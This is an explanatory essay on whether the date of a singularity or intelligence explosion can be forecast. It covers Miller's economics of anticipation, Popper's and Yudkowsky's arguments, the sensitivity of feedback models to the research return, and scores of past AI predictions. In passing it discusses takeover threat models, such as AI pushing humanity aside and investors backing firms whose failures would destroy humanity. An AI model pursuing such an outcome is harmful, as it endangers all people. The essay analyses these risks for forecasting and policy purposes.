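The bomb comes from the futurist David Wood, who wrote the Transpolitica text. He imagines a terrorist who has wired a nuclear bomb to a trigger that depends on radioactive decay. Nobody can predict when it will explode, though the result will clearly be devastating. The chance remark comes from an 1873 essay by the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, which Wood quotes. Maxwell was writing about "singular points", where an influence too small to take into account has enormous effects.

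Vinge's singularity is like an election in that its date could be predictable even if what follows is not, as long as a 25-year window counts as predicting the date. The law sets an election's date and the voters decide the result, so uncertainty about the result doesn't make the date uncertain. Similarly, in Vinge's argument, the date depends on what chipmakers and researchers do before the first superhuman mind exists, while life afterwards depends on what that mind does. But no law fixes the date of a singularity, so anyone who gives a date still needs evidence for it.

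Even the bomb's timing isn't completely unknown. If the trigger is a single atom with a half-life of ten years, the chance that the bomb has exploded within *t* years is

P(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/10)

This gives a 7% chance of an explosion within one year, a 50% chance within ten, and a 90% chance that it comes between nine months and 43 years from now. An atom doesn't age, so if the bomb is still intact after twenty years, the median is still ten years away. A forecast of "about ten years" would have been correct in each of those years.

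A predicted date that keeps moving later is therefore not always a sign of bad forecasting. But this defence doesn't work for Vinge, because if hardware is catching up with the brain, the wait should get shorter every year, and his window ends in four years.

Wood considers both the timing and the outcome of the singularity unpredictable, which puts it in the same cell as the war, but he argues for each separately. His doubts about timing concern progress before the event, such as whether human-level AI needs a dozen new ideas or just one. He prefers giving each date a probability to making a single firm prediction, but warns that even the probabilities are very hard to estimate.

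### When the aftermath affects the date

Some definitions make the date depend on what follows it. Wood's definition of the singularity includes a radical break in human history that takes a decade at most. If AI surpassed the best experts in 2031, whether a singularity in Wood's sense began that year would depend on what happened by 2041, so uncertainty about the consequences makes the date uncertain too. Transformative AI is also defined by its consequences, but an AI could qualify as TED-AI before it had changed anything outside the laboratory.

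The feedback from AI to AI research also connects the date to what follows it. People still direct the research that would lead to a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), so a forecaster can date that milestone by studying people, chips and budgets. After that, the date of superintelligence depends on what the automated researchers discover, and the limit Vinge described on foreseeing the future starts to apply. Physical constraints still help forecasters, since even a very capable AI has to wait for a chip factory to be built, but the later a milestone comes, the more its date depends on the work of AIs that don't exist yet.

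Or the same cause might determine both the date and what follows it. AI might surpass human intelligence in 2028 if a careless company leads its development, for example, and in 2033 if a careful one does. Nobody knows which will lead, so both the date and the outcome are uncertain, and an early arrival would be a bad sign.

Finally, people who believe that a singularity will make them rich or kill them may change how they save, study and invest long before it happens, and governments may try to slow it down. Miller has worked on the economic side of this since at least 2008.

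### Miller's confidence and his borrowed dates

Miller teaches economics at Smith College in Massachusetts and wrote *Singularity Rising* (2012). In *Bracing for an Intelligence Explosion*, he defines a singularity as a threshold in time at which enhanced intelligence radically remakes civilisation. He is confident it will come, because there are many independent ways to increase intelligence and strong economic and military incentives to pursue them. The two main ways are faster computer chips and cheaper gene sequencing, which might let parents have far more intelligent children.

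Vinge also treated the number of routes to superhuman intelligence as a reason for confidence. If four independent routes each had a 30% chance of succeeding by 2045, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. But three of the routes depended largely on better computer hardware. If those three succeeded or failed together, the chance would fall to 1 − 0.7², or 51%.

This argument supports the claim that a singularity will happen more than it supports any particular year. In *Miller's Singularity Rising*, his review of the book, Hanson noted that Miller never says which route is likely or when any of them will succeed. Yet Miller calls Kurzweil's forecast of 2045 "robust", and he gives readers personal advice as though something will happen in their lifetimes.

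He has since endorsed an earlier date for a different milestone. Khan reports in *James Miller*, the notes to a later podcast interview, that Miller strongly agrees with Kurzweil that AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030, and that he expects nearly god-like AI around 2050. He was disappointed by progress in human biological engineering, which leaves computers as the main route. His dates therefore depend largely on Kurzweil's extrapolation of computing power.

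Miller, like Vinge, is less certain about what will follow the singularity than about when it will happen. In an interview summarised in Technology Liberation Front's *James Miller on the economics of the singularity* (2012), he argued that economic output is a product of human brains, so smarter minds could produce things that people today can't imagine. In the later podcast, he gave a 10% chance that people become immortal and a 90% chance that AI pushes humanity aside and consumes the available resources.

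### Saving for a future that may not need money

Miller also predicted how expecting a singularity would change people's behavior. "Long before there is a singularity, people will come to expect it," he told a conference in 2008, as reported by Ganapati (2008) in *Expectation of Machine Intelligence Could Change Social Behavior, Says Economist*. He thought this was very likely to happen within 20 years, by 2028. People who expected it would save less for retirement, which would raise interest rates, and spend more on things like safer cars to improve their chances of living to see it, according to the Kurzweil Library's summary of the report.

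In *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement*, Schrager (January 2026) disputed Musk's prediction that AI would create such abundance that people wouldn't need to save for retirement in a decade or two. She argued that AI can't suspend the basic laws of economics.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish explain why good and bad expectations have the same effect on saving. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to put money aside now, and so do people who expect to be dead. A standard formula for the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) is

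r = ρ + δ + γg

Here ρ is people's impatience, δ is the yearly risk that everyone dies, *g* is the expected growth in consumption per person, and γ measures how strongly people prefer to spread their consumption evenly over time. If ρ is 1% and γ is 1, then 2% expected growth with no risk of extinction gives an interest rate of 3%. The rate rises to 11% if people expect 10% growth instead, or if they still expect 2% growth but also an 8% yearly risk of extinction. A jump in interest rates could therefore show that investors expected something enormous soon, without showing whether they expected it to be good or bad.

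Higher interest rates would in turn affect the date. Raising the rate from 3% to 11% cuts the present value of $100 due in ten years from $74 to $35, but cuts that of $100 due in two years only from $94 to $81. Expensive borrowing would therefore hold back power stations and chip factories much more than software, which can pay for itself quickly.

However, rates might not rise that much. A company has little reason to borrow for a factory that AI will make obsolete in five years, and less borrowing pulls rates down. In one scenario from Miller's book, described by Danaylov (2013) in *James D. Miller on Singularity Rising*, businesses rethink their investments because they expect a period of intense "creative destruction". People might also save more. In the model from *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI*, AI labour goes to those who already hold capital, which gives everyone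 a reason to build up wealth before AI arrives.

Miller (2023), in *Expecting the Future*, suggests that young people may also invest less in education if they think AI will make their skills obsolete before they reach middle age. If the AI then took longer than they expected, fewer trained people would be available to build it.

### Would investors speed it up or slow it down?

Miller describes three possible results of a company's attempt to build AGI. The company can fail, make its investors rich, or set off an intelligence explosion that destroys the value of money, whether by ending scarcity or by killing everyone. In *Some Economic Incentives Facing a Business that Might Bring About a Technological Singularity*, Miller argues that a company in this position is likely to behave in ways that harm society.

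Selfish investors ignore any future in which money is worthless. Suppose a company has a 10% chance of paying back eight times what investors put in, and otherwise loses everything. On average they would get back 80 cents per dollar, so they refuse. Now suppose the company changes its plan so that every failure destroys humanity. Investors ignore those failures, since no other investment would have paid off either, and count only the cases in which the company pays eightfold, so the added danger is all that makes the company attractive to them.

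In the interview *James Miller on Unusual Incentives Facing AGI Companies* (Muehlhauser, 2013), Miller responded to the objection that investors could refuse to fund such a company. He compared their choice to investing in a mine that contains a precious metal and perhaps also a monster that would destroy civilisation. One investor's refusal barely changes the chance that somebody will dig, so each investor might as well share in the profits. If investors reason this way, expecting an intelligence explosion makes it happen sooner.

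But Miller also argues, in Hanson's summary of the book, that development might slow just before an expected explosion if investors think everyone else will gain or lose as much as they will. Suppose $100 of shares pays $15 a year until an explosion makes everyone rich and the shares worthless. If the explosion is ten years away, the shares pay $150 in total. If it is two years away, they pay $30, and a selfish investor would rather spend the $100 now and let others pay for the explosion. So the more firmly investors believed the explosion was near, the less money they would put into the development needed to produce it.

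The two arguments are compatible because the first is about which shares to buy and the second is about whether to buy shares at all. If belief in a singularity halved total saving, AI companies would have to attract twice as large a fraction of it to keep the same funding. Which effect is stronger depends largely on how many profitable years investors expect before money loses its value.

Hanson accepts the logic of the first argument but considers its assumptions extreme. Miller imagines a single public company that builds the entire system at once and remakes the world overnight, whereas Hanson expects many firms to each add small improvements to small parts. Hanson also notes that most private firms are run by a controlling shareholder, who would consider the futures that a share price leaves out. Miller concedes that his analysis is worthless if an intelligence explosion is unlikely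 enough, and that the history of technology favours Hanson's view.

So far, the AI industry looks more like Hanson's description, with several companies releasing a series of improved models. The infrastructure boom and the rise in Anthropic's shares don't suggest that funding is slowing. Most investors either don't expect an explosion within the next few years or expect to make a lot of money first.

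## Arguments that the date cannot be known, and the replies

Vinge and Miller doubted that anyone can foresee life after the singularity, but both were willing to date its arrival. Other writers think that even the date cannot be known. The oldest argument for that view comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who was criticizing Marxism rather than AI.

### Popper and the growth of knowledge

In the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, Popper set out to refute every theory that claims to predict the stages of history. A blog post about the book, *Can we predict the future course of history?*, outlines his reasoning. Its core is two premises and a conclusion:

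1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

Popper supported the second premise by arguing that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". For example, if someone in 1957 had fully understood how the internet would work, that understanding would already have been part of the knowledge of 1957. Popper later offered a formal proof that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results. If the argument works, it applies to the singularity, which would depend on new knowledge more than almost any other event.

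The best reply is that predicting when a discovery will come takes much less knowledge than saying what it will be. Anyone who could write out tomorrow's proof today would already have it. But at the start of the twentieth century, some people predicted television without knowing how to build a set. Forecasts based on the falling price of computing rely on the same distinction.

In Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History*, the philosopher David Gordon attacks the second premise more directly. He thinks it is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means whatever people don't know yet, then nobody knows it now, but that doesn't prevent anyone from predicting some of what people will later accept. He compares Popper to a professor who tells a class that they won't know some of the exam answers, because nobody can know an answer they don't know. The professor's reason is true,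 but a well-prepared student may still know every answer.

Popper's objection to forecasts based on rates, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains, is that a scientific law holds everywhere, whereas a trend describes one stretch of history and can reverse when the conditions behind it change. Astronomers can predict eclipses because the solar system is isolated and repeats itself, but human society is neither isolated nor repetitive. Von Foerster's population curve, for example, fitted two thousand years of data but failed within decades, once families chose to have fewer children.

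But Popper also said that his argument doesn't rule out predicting what will happen under stated conditions. Careful AI forecasts already take that form, for example by assuming that companies keep buying chips and that no government stops them. Judging whether those conditions will hold requires evidence as well as logic. The argument also doesn't rule out having good reason to think one decade more likely than another.

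### Breakthroughs that nobody saw coming

Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves had a more practical objection. They published "The Singularity Isn't Near" in *MIT Technology Review* in October 2011, in the week of a Singularity Summit in New York, according to Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*. Their case against Kurzweil's 2045 runs roughly as follows:

1. Human-level AI needs new software as well as faster hardware, and that software needs major scientific breakthroughs.
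2. Breakthroughs come irregularly, and rarely when people predict them.
3. Therefore a steady hardware trend can't date human-level AI.

AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* reports that Allen and Greaves saw three ways to get the software: understanding the brain in detail, copying a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch. They thought the first two needed far more neuroscience than anyone would have by 2045, and that AI research was nowhere near the third. They also described a "complexity brake". *Existential risk from AI* reproduces extracts in which they argue that the more deeply scientists study a natural system, the more specialised knowledge each further step requires.

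Allen and Greaves concluded that the singularity would be "a very long time coming", but that doesn't follow from irregular progress. If nobody can predict breakthroughs, they may come early as easily as late. The complexity brake could justify a late date, but it is a claim about rates, so its strength has to be measured. It is much the same as β in the feedback equation, which measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. AI Impacts similarly argues that slow progress over a long distance doesn't rule out arrival by a particular year unless somebody measures both the speed and the distance.

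Events since 2011 support their premise about breakthroughs but count against their conclusion. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls in *On being wrong about AI* that hardly anyone, including most AI experts, predicted how far neural networks would advance from about 2012. This progress came by the third route, without a detailed understanding of the brain. Kurzweil was among the few who foresaw it, but Aaronson had dismissed him because dates like 2045 seemed too precise to come from any sound method.

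Yudkowsky extended the argument to the people closest to a breakthrough in an essay from 2017, *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence*. It can be put like this:

1. Even inventors have thought their own advances were decades away, or impossible, a few years before they succeeded.
2. Everyone else knows less about the work than they did.
3. Therefore nobody can say with confidence when AGI will come, except perhaps a year or two ahead.

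Yudkowsky thinks people judge how far off a technology is by how hard the problem feels with their present tools. It feels equally hard until they see the solution, so it can seem decades away whether the wait will be fifty years or two. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, and they flew in 1903. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he was in charge of the first one. Yudkowsky once asked a panel of well-known AI researchers, most of whom had agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive feat they were sure AI couldn't achieve within two years, and after a silence he got two tentative answers.

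The essay's title refers to a 1968 psychology experiment in which smoke filled a room where students were answering a questionnaire. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. A fire alarm makes it socially acceptable to leave, and Yudkowsky expects no equivalent for AGI because people will be able to explain away every sign. METR's report on Anthropic is the strongest sign yet of AI speeding up its own development, but people can still reasonably dispute how much it proves, which fits his prediction so far.

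The Wright and Fermi stories are weaker evidence about dates than they seem. Yudkowsky picked cases in which insiders guessed too late, and he accepts that people also said "fifty years" when it was fifty years. Fermi's 90% confidence that a chain reaction was impossible left a 10% chance that it was possible, and events given a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. In these stories, neither man was extending a measured trend, whereas forecasters in 2026 have several years of data on what AI can do.

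The reply to Popper therefore works here too, but how well it works depends on how many advances are still missing. Suppose a milestone needs a single breakthrough of a kind that comes at random, once every five years on average. The expected wait is five years, but the middle 80% of outcomes runs from about six months to eleven and a half years. If the milestone instead needs twenty small advances, which come at random four times a year on average, the expected wait is still five years, but the middle 80% runs only from 3.6 to 6.5 years, because the long and short waits between advances largely cancel out.

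AI progress comes from both gradual improvement and single large advances. Thousands of small improvements make training more efficient, but Epoch AI found that one change, the arrival of reasoning models, could account for much of the recent speed-up. Forecasts of coding ability over the next year or two depend mostly on small advances, while a forecast of AI that can choose good research directions may depend on an insight that nobody has had yet.

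A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay compared the wait to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. The expected wait is always 20 more rolls, even just before the 1 comes up, much like the wait for Wood's radioactive bomb. But this assumes that the number of sides is known. Suppose instead that the die is equally likely to have 10 sides or 40, so the expected wait is 25 rolls. After 20 rolls without a 1, the die is about five times as likely to have 40 sides as 10, and the expected wait has risen to 35 more rolls. Time without a breakthrough is therefore evidence that such breakthroughs are rare, and a forecaster who has only that evidence should move the predicted date later by more than a year each year.

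Recent experience supports Yudkowsky in one respect. Few outsiders follow AI research more closely than Lifland and colleagues, yet METR's November report surprised them. Their new date for a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), 2027, is only a year ahead, so it is within the one or two years that Yudkowsky allows.

### Small errors that move the date by years

According to the next argument, people can forecast rates, but to date an intelligence explosion they would need to know one rate more precisely than is possible.

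1. Once AI does its own research, the pace of progress depends on r, the return to research.
2. When r is close to 1, a small change in it moves the date of the explosion by years or removes the explosion altogether.
3. The best estimates of r are close to 1 and very uncertain.
4. Therefore nobody can date the explosion.

The feedback equation makes the second premise exact. With AI doing all the research on a fixed stock of chips, software capability S grows at a rate proportional to S^(λ−β). If β is 1, r equals λ and the exponent is r − 1. Each doubling of S then multiplies the growth rate by 2^(r−1), so the next doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the last. If the first takes six months and r is above 1, infinitely many doublings fit into

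T = 6 / (1 − 2^(1−r)) months

T is about 20 months if r = 1.5 and about 46 months if r = 1.2. If r is 1 or less, T has no finite value.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates how uncertain r is. Tadepalli, a researcher at the AI policy organisation GovAI, separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much of that work it does per chip. Neither can make up for a lack of the other. More copies of a weak AI eventually stop helping, just as no number of first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Automating more tasks without efficiency gains doesn't help for long either, because the same chips are spread over more work. An explosion therefore needs a return above 1 on both, and the smaller return determines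 its speed.

Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). The efficiency return was the smaller of the two in 80% of the simulations, and 49% of all simulations produced an explosion. The table applies the formula to the ends and middle of the efficiency interval and to the round values above.

| r | Three doublings (8-fold) | Ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | Infinitely many doublings |
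|---|---|---|---|
| 2.52 | 9 months | 9 months | 9 months |
| 1.5 | 13 months | 20 months | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 16 months | 35 months | 46 months |
| 1.07 | 17 months | 49 months | Almost 11 years |
| 1 | 18 months | 5 years | Never |
| 0.45 | 28 months | 48 years | Never |

The last column strongly supports the argument, since plausible values of r give anything from nine months to never. The best reply is in the first column, where an eightfold improvement takes between nine and 28 months across the whole interval. Small differences in r add up only over many doublings, so they hardly affect the next few milestones. They affect the date of a SAR even less, because people still do much of the research that leads up to it.

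There are also good reasons not to treat the last column as a forecast. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, treats an infinite value only as a sign that the equation must have stopped describing the world by then. He adds that AI improves in rounds, with each system helping to build the next, and that each round takes time. Infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period only if that time shrinks towards zero fast enough. If building and testing a new system always took at least a week, no more than 52 rounds could fit into a year, and each would bring only a finite gain. Progress could still be faster than exponential, but AI's capability would not become infinite on any date.

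Forecasters can avoid the problem by dating a finite change. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) defines an explosion as AI compressing years of progress into months or less. That event has a date even if growth later levels off. For a thousandfold improvement, however, the times in the table still range from nine months to 48 years, which is too wide to be much use as a forecast.

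Even an exact value of r wouldn't fix the date, because λ and β also matter separately. The table is probably too fast for r above 1. It sets β to 1, so r can exceed 1 only if λ does, but duplicated work normally keeps λ at or below 1. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, r is still 1.5, but infinitely many doublings take 46 months instead of 20. The model also leaves out the shortage of chips for experiments. According to *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), this shortage would make the feedback die out if thinking is a poor substitute for computing power.

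Some of this uncertainty should shrink. Tadepalli calculates that learning just the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. Explosions occurred in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten, and AI companies have much of the data that could narrow the range. METR is most uncertain about how much a more capable model speeds up the search for better algorithms, but companies could measure that too.

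*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that the feedback from AI self-improvement doesn't become self-sustaining at any particular level of intelligence. A system with plenty of chips could pass that point while an equally capable one did not, because it was working in a field whose easy discoveries had already been made.

In a 2005 blog post, *The singularity and the knife-edge*, the economist John Quiggin described a similar knife-edge in the market for computing. It depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. If the elasticity is e, each halving of the price multiplies total spending by about 2^(e−1). Ten halvings, which take twenty years if prices halve every two, would quadruple spending at an elasticity of 1.2 and cut it to a quarter at 0.8. In the first case, computing makes up more and more of the economy,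 and overall growth moves toward computing's own pace of improvement. In the second, computing becomes nearly free and stops mattering to growth. Quiggin thought that growth would continue at its usual rate of about 3% a year only if the elasticity stayed very close to 1.

Quiggin (2026), in a new introduction to *The singularity and the knife-edge*, applies this to AI. If superintelligent agents become a reality, he expects AI to take over the economy. Otherwise, it may transform fields such as coding and mathematics but leave most others largely unchanged, in which case investors will lose most of the money they have put into data centres. He finds the second outcome a bit more plausible but says nobody can tell for sure. The outcome affects dates as well as profits, because AI sales pay for the chips used to develop it.

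However, the elasticity may stay near 1 for a reason. In 2005, Quiggin suggested that many problems may resemble weather forecasting, where each equal improvement requires multiplying the computing power. By his account, demand has kept computing's share of the economy broadly constant for decades. If something like that keeps the elasticity near 1, the share is easier to forecast than the arithmetic implies.

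### Forecasts that change what they predict

Even a forecaster who knew all these quantities would face another difficulty, because people can read the forecast and act on it.

1. The date depends on what investors, companies and governments decide.
2. A forecast that they believe changes those decisions.
3. Therefore publishing a forecast can make it wrong.

A forecast can make the event it predicts more or less likely. OpenAI is trying to meet its own target of automating AI research by March 2028, and Miller described how expecting an intelligence explosion might either attract money to AI companies or drive it away. Other forecasts are warnings, meant to help prevent what they predict. In the same post that forecasts a SAR in 2027, Lifland and colleagues call it "incredibly urgent" to pause or slow frontier development. They don't think companies are on track to make such a system reliably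 follow human intentions, and they expect China could probably steal the recipe for training it. Ideally, they would like an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

Others with more power over the date have made similar proposals. In September, Amodei called for a slowdown, with support from rival companies. It would come with common safety standards and give outside safety organisations access to internal systems. Anthropic and OpenAI both released stronger models in November, so there was no obvious slowdown within two months, but it is too soon to tell whether the proposal will have an effect.

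The best reply is that forecasters can allow for the reaction. Suppose the chance of a SAR by the end of 2027 is 80% if nobody expects one, and falls steadily to 40% as the published probability rises to 100%, so that publishing a probability p makes the true chance 0.8 − 0.4p. A forecast of 80% would then be wrong, because publishing it lowers the true chance to 48%, but a forecast of 57% would be right, because publishing it lowers the true chance to 57%. As long as the true chance changes gradually with the published figure, there is always some figure that remains correct after people have heard it.

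That stops working if the response is abrupt. Suppose governments impose a pause whenever the published chance is above 50%, and the true chance is 80% without a pause and 10% with one. Publishing 80% triggers the pause, which lowers the true chance to 10%, while publishing 10% avoids the pause and leaves the true chance at 80%. No single published number is correct, but the forecaster can still publish both and say which policy each one assumes.

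Lifland and colleagues do the first half of this when they assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown". Under this condition, their forecast is not refuted if their own warning causes such a slowdown, and Popper's argument allows conditional predictions of this kind. But "substantial" is vague. If companies delay a few releases in 2027 and no SAR appears, the forecasters could blame the slowdown and their critics could blame the forecast. Stating in advance what would count as substantial, such as a six-month halt to the largest training runs, would prevent most of this disagreement. A reader who wants to know what will happen also needs the probability of a slowdown, which is a political forecast that benchmarks and growth equations do little to inform.

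### What "cannot be dated" could mean

The weakest version of the claim that the date cannot be known is that nobody can name the exact year. All four arguments support this, and careful forecasters agree. Even the AI Futures Project, whose dates are among the earliest, is far from sure that top-expert-dominating AI will arrive before 2028.

A stronger reading of the claim that the date cannot be known is that nobody can give a range of probabilities narrow enough to be useful. How narrow the range must be depends on the decision. A parliament that needs three years to pass a law can make good use of knowing that the chance of AGI by 2030 is nearer 50% than 5%, even if it doesn't know the year. The sensitivity argument makes a good case for this stronger claim when the event is a thousandfold improvement or the end of an intelligence explosion, but not when it is a milestone a few doublings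 away. The argument from breakthroughs supports the claim for any milestone that depends on one missing insight. The reflexivity argument supports it only for forecasts that ignore policy, and only if governments or companies would respond abruptly.

In its strongest sense, the claim that the date cannot be known means that informed forecasts are no better than ignorant ones. Testing this requires a forecast that an ignorant person could make. Suppose she knows only that researchers have tried to build human-level AI since 1956 and had not succeeded after seventy years. If she assumes that every year has the same unknown chance of success, and considers all values of that chance equally likely at the start, a standard rule gives a probability of m / (m + 71) for success within the next *m* years. That is 25% by 2050 and 50% by 2097.

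Anyone who thinks forecasters can't improve on the ignorant forecaster's figures has to believe that nothing else people have learned about AI since 1956 bears on the date. Popper's second premise, which rules out all rational methods, comes closest to this, but it concerns what will be discovered, not when. Yudkowsky doesn't believe that the evidence is irrelevant either. In the fire-alarm essay, he describes changing his mind when the program AlphaGo used fairly general methods to beat the best human players at the board game Go. The only way to find out whether forecasters who use such evidence do better than the ignorant one is to score their predictions.

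## How past forecasts have fared

Nobody can measure a forecast's error until the event happens, and by most forecasters' definitions, human-level AI hasn't arrived. Every forecast of it whose date has passed was therefore too early, and the rest can't be scored yet. The only forecasts known to have been too late are for smaller milestones that AI has already reached, such as a score on a mathematics test.

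### Ninety-five predictions of human-level AI

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each one to a single year. He took the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, the year by which the forecaster saw a 50% chance of human-level AI if there was one, and the median expert's answer if a source reported many opinions.

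The experts' dates often differed by fifty years. The clearest pattern was that about a third of the predictions put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead. Forecasters who knew something about the date would have named roughly the same years in 1960 as in 2000, whereas forecasters who always said "twenty years" would have named years four decades apart. But Armstrong and Sotala considered the cluster only weak evidence of such a habit, and two thirds of the predictions lay outside that range.

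They also found that 15 predictions that had already failed looked much like the rest, and suggested that newer predictions might suffer from the same errors. This comparison is weaker than it seems, because nobody had built human-level AI by 2012, so any prediction due by then had to fail, however good its reasoning.

The paper's most quoted finding, that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from amateurs', was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data didn't record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column showing whether a prediction relied on expert authority, as opposed to a model or an argument. Kurzweil, Moravec and Good each appeared as both experts and amateurs. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again by profession. He found that 54% of predictions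 by AGI researchers gave a date 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else.

The groups differ, but that doesn't show which is right. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to make it their career. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) estimated that asking a group selected for optimism moves the median forecast about two decades earlier, and that relying on volunteered statements instead of surveys moves it less than a decade earlier.

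Armstrong and Sotala also tested the Maes–Garreau law, which says that people predict marvels will arrive shortly before their own deaths. The magazine editor Kevin Kelly named it in 2007 after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the writer Joel Garreau. Of the 55 predictions for which the researchers could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 (22%) put human-level AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death. About 17% would have fallen there by chance if the dates had been spread evenly over the sixty years around that point. The test was strict, since someone who hopes to live to see AI might also name a year long before their expected death. But the result gives no reason to dismiss a date because of the forecaster's age.

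### Good's dates and the early optimists

I. J. Good's forecasts failed one after another. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early predictions to their original sources, found that Good guessed in 1959 that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which put it between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he predicted that machines would take over the hardest problems of science in 1978. In 1965 he thought an ultraintelligent machine more likely than not before the end of the century, and in 1970 he dated it to about 1994, give or take ten years, which was sixteen years later than the date he had given in 1962.

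Other famous failed forecasts are less clear-cut. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable of any human work within twenty years, but in the same passage he expected people to keep jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment. A 1970 article in *Life* magazine quoted his colleague Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article contained many other errors. John McCarthy, who had founded Stanford's AI project, said in 1977 that the remaining work would take "five to 500 years", a range so wide that the forecast is very unlikely to fail but is of little use.

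Enthusiasts' statements also give a misleading picture of what the field believed. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50. If the middle group's answers were spread evenly, the median was about 2014. That was probably too early as well, but by much less than Good's dates. Under Armstrong's rule, a survey like this counts as one prediction, the same as a single article by an enthusiast. Muehlhauser adds that about 70% of the individual forecasts in a related collection came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists in the 1990s, and people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012.

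### Todd's scores

Recent forecasts, by contrast, have mostly underestimated progress. In October 2026, Todd compared his own forecasts and other people's with the previous 18 months of progress. The public and the superforecasters had both underestimated it by more than AI experts had. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, and someone who read their "in six months" as "in six to 18 months" would have forecast well. The table shows the main measures, including LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems.

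| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
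| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Todd had expected FrontierMath to reach 97% in 2030, so AI nearly reached his forecast score more than three years early. He blames two mistakes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend that had begun in 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. He also expected scores to rise by a similar number of points each year, but low scores tend to multiply until they approach the maximum. If a model's score rises from 2% to 4% in a year, adding two points a year gives 12% four years later, while doubling the score each year gives 64%.

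Almost no one foresaw how fast AI would progress in mathematics. In the December 2024 survey of AI researchers, the median date for AI solving an open problem of the rank of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions with a million-dollar reward each, was about 2054. Todd reports that AI solved one of them, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, less than two years after the survey and about 28 years before the median date. The same survey's combined date for HLMI was 2042, so the researchers expected machines to do every task better than people twelve years before AI solved one such problem. That makes it hard to believe that they worked out either date carefully.

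Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. Forecasters often grade such answers with the Brier score, which is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. Todd's score is 0.93², or 0.86, while someone who knew nothing and said 50% would have scored 0.25. One question can't establish whether a forecaster is good, but this one shows how heavily the Brier score penalizes a confident error. In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala had used the Riemann hypothesis as their example of a problem whose solution nobody can date, because it needs insight instead of steady work. Forecasters did fail to date the 2026 solution, and the uncertainty that Armstrong and Sotala recommended would have produced a better score than Todd's 7%.

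### What forecasters got right

Todd and most other forecasters expected AI to have had no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. This is little evidence of forecasting skill, because anyone who assumed that next year would resemble last year would have been right too.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored forecasts from a survey of 421 people that closed in January 2025. Most respondents were fairly new to the field, and half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030.

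| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
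| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

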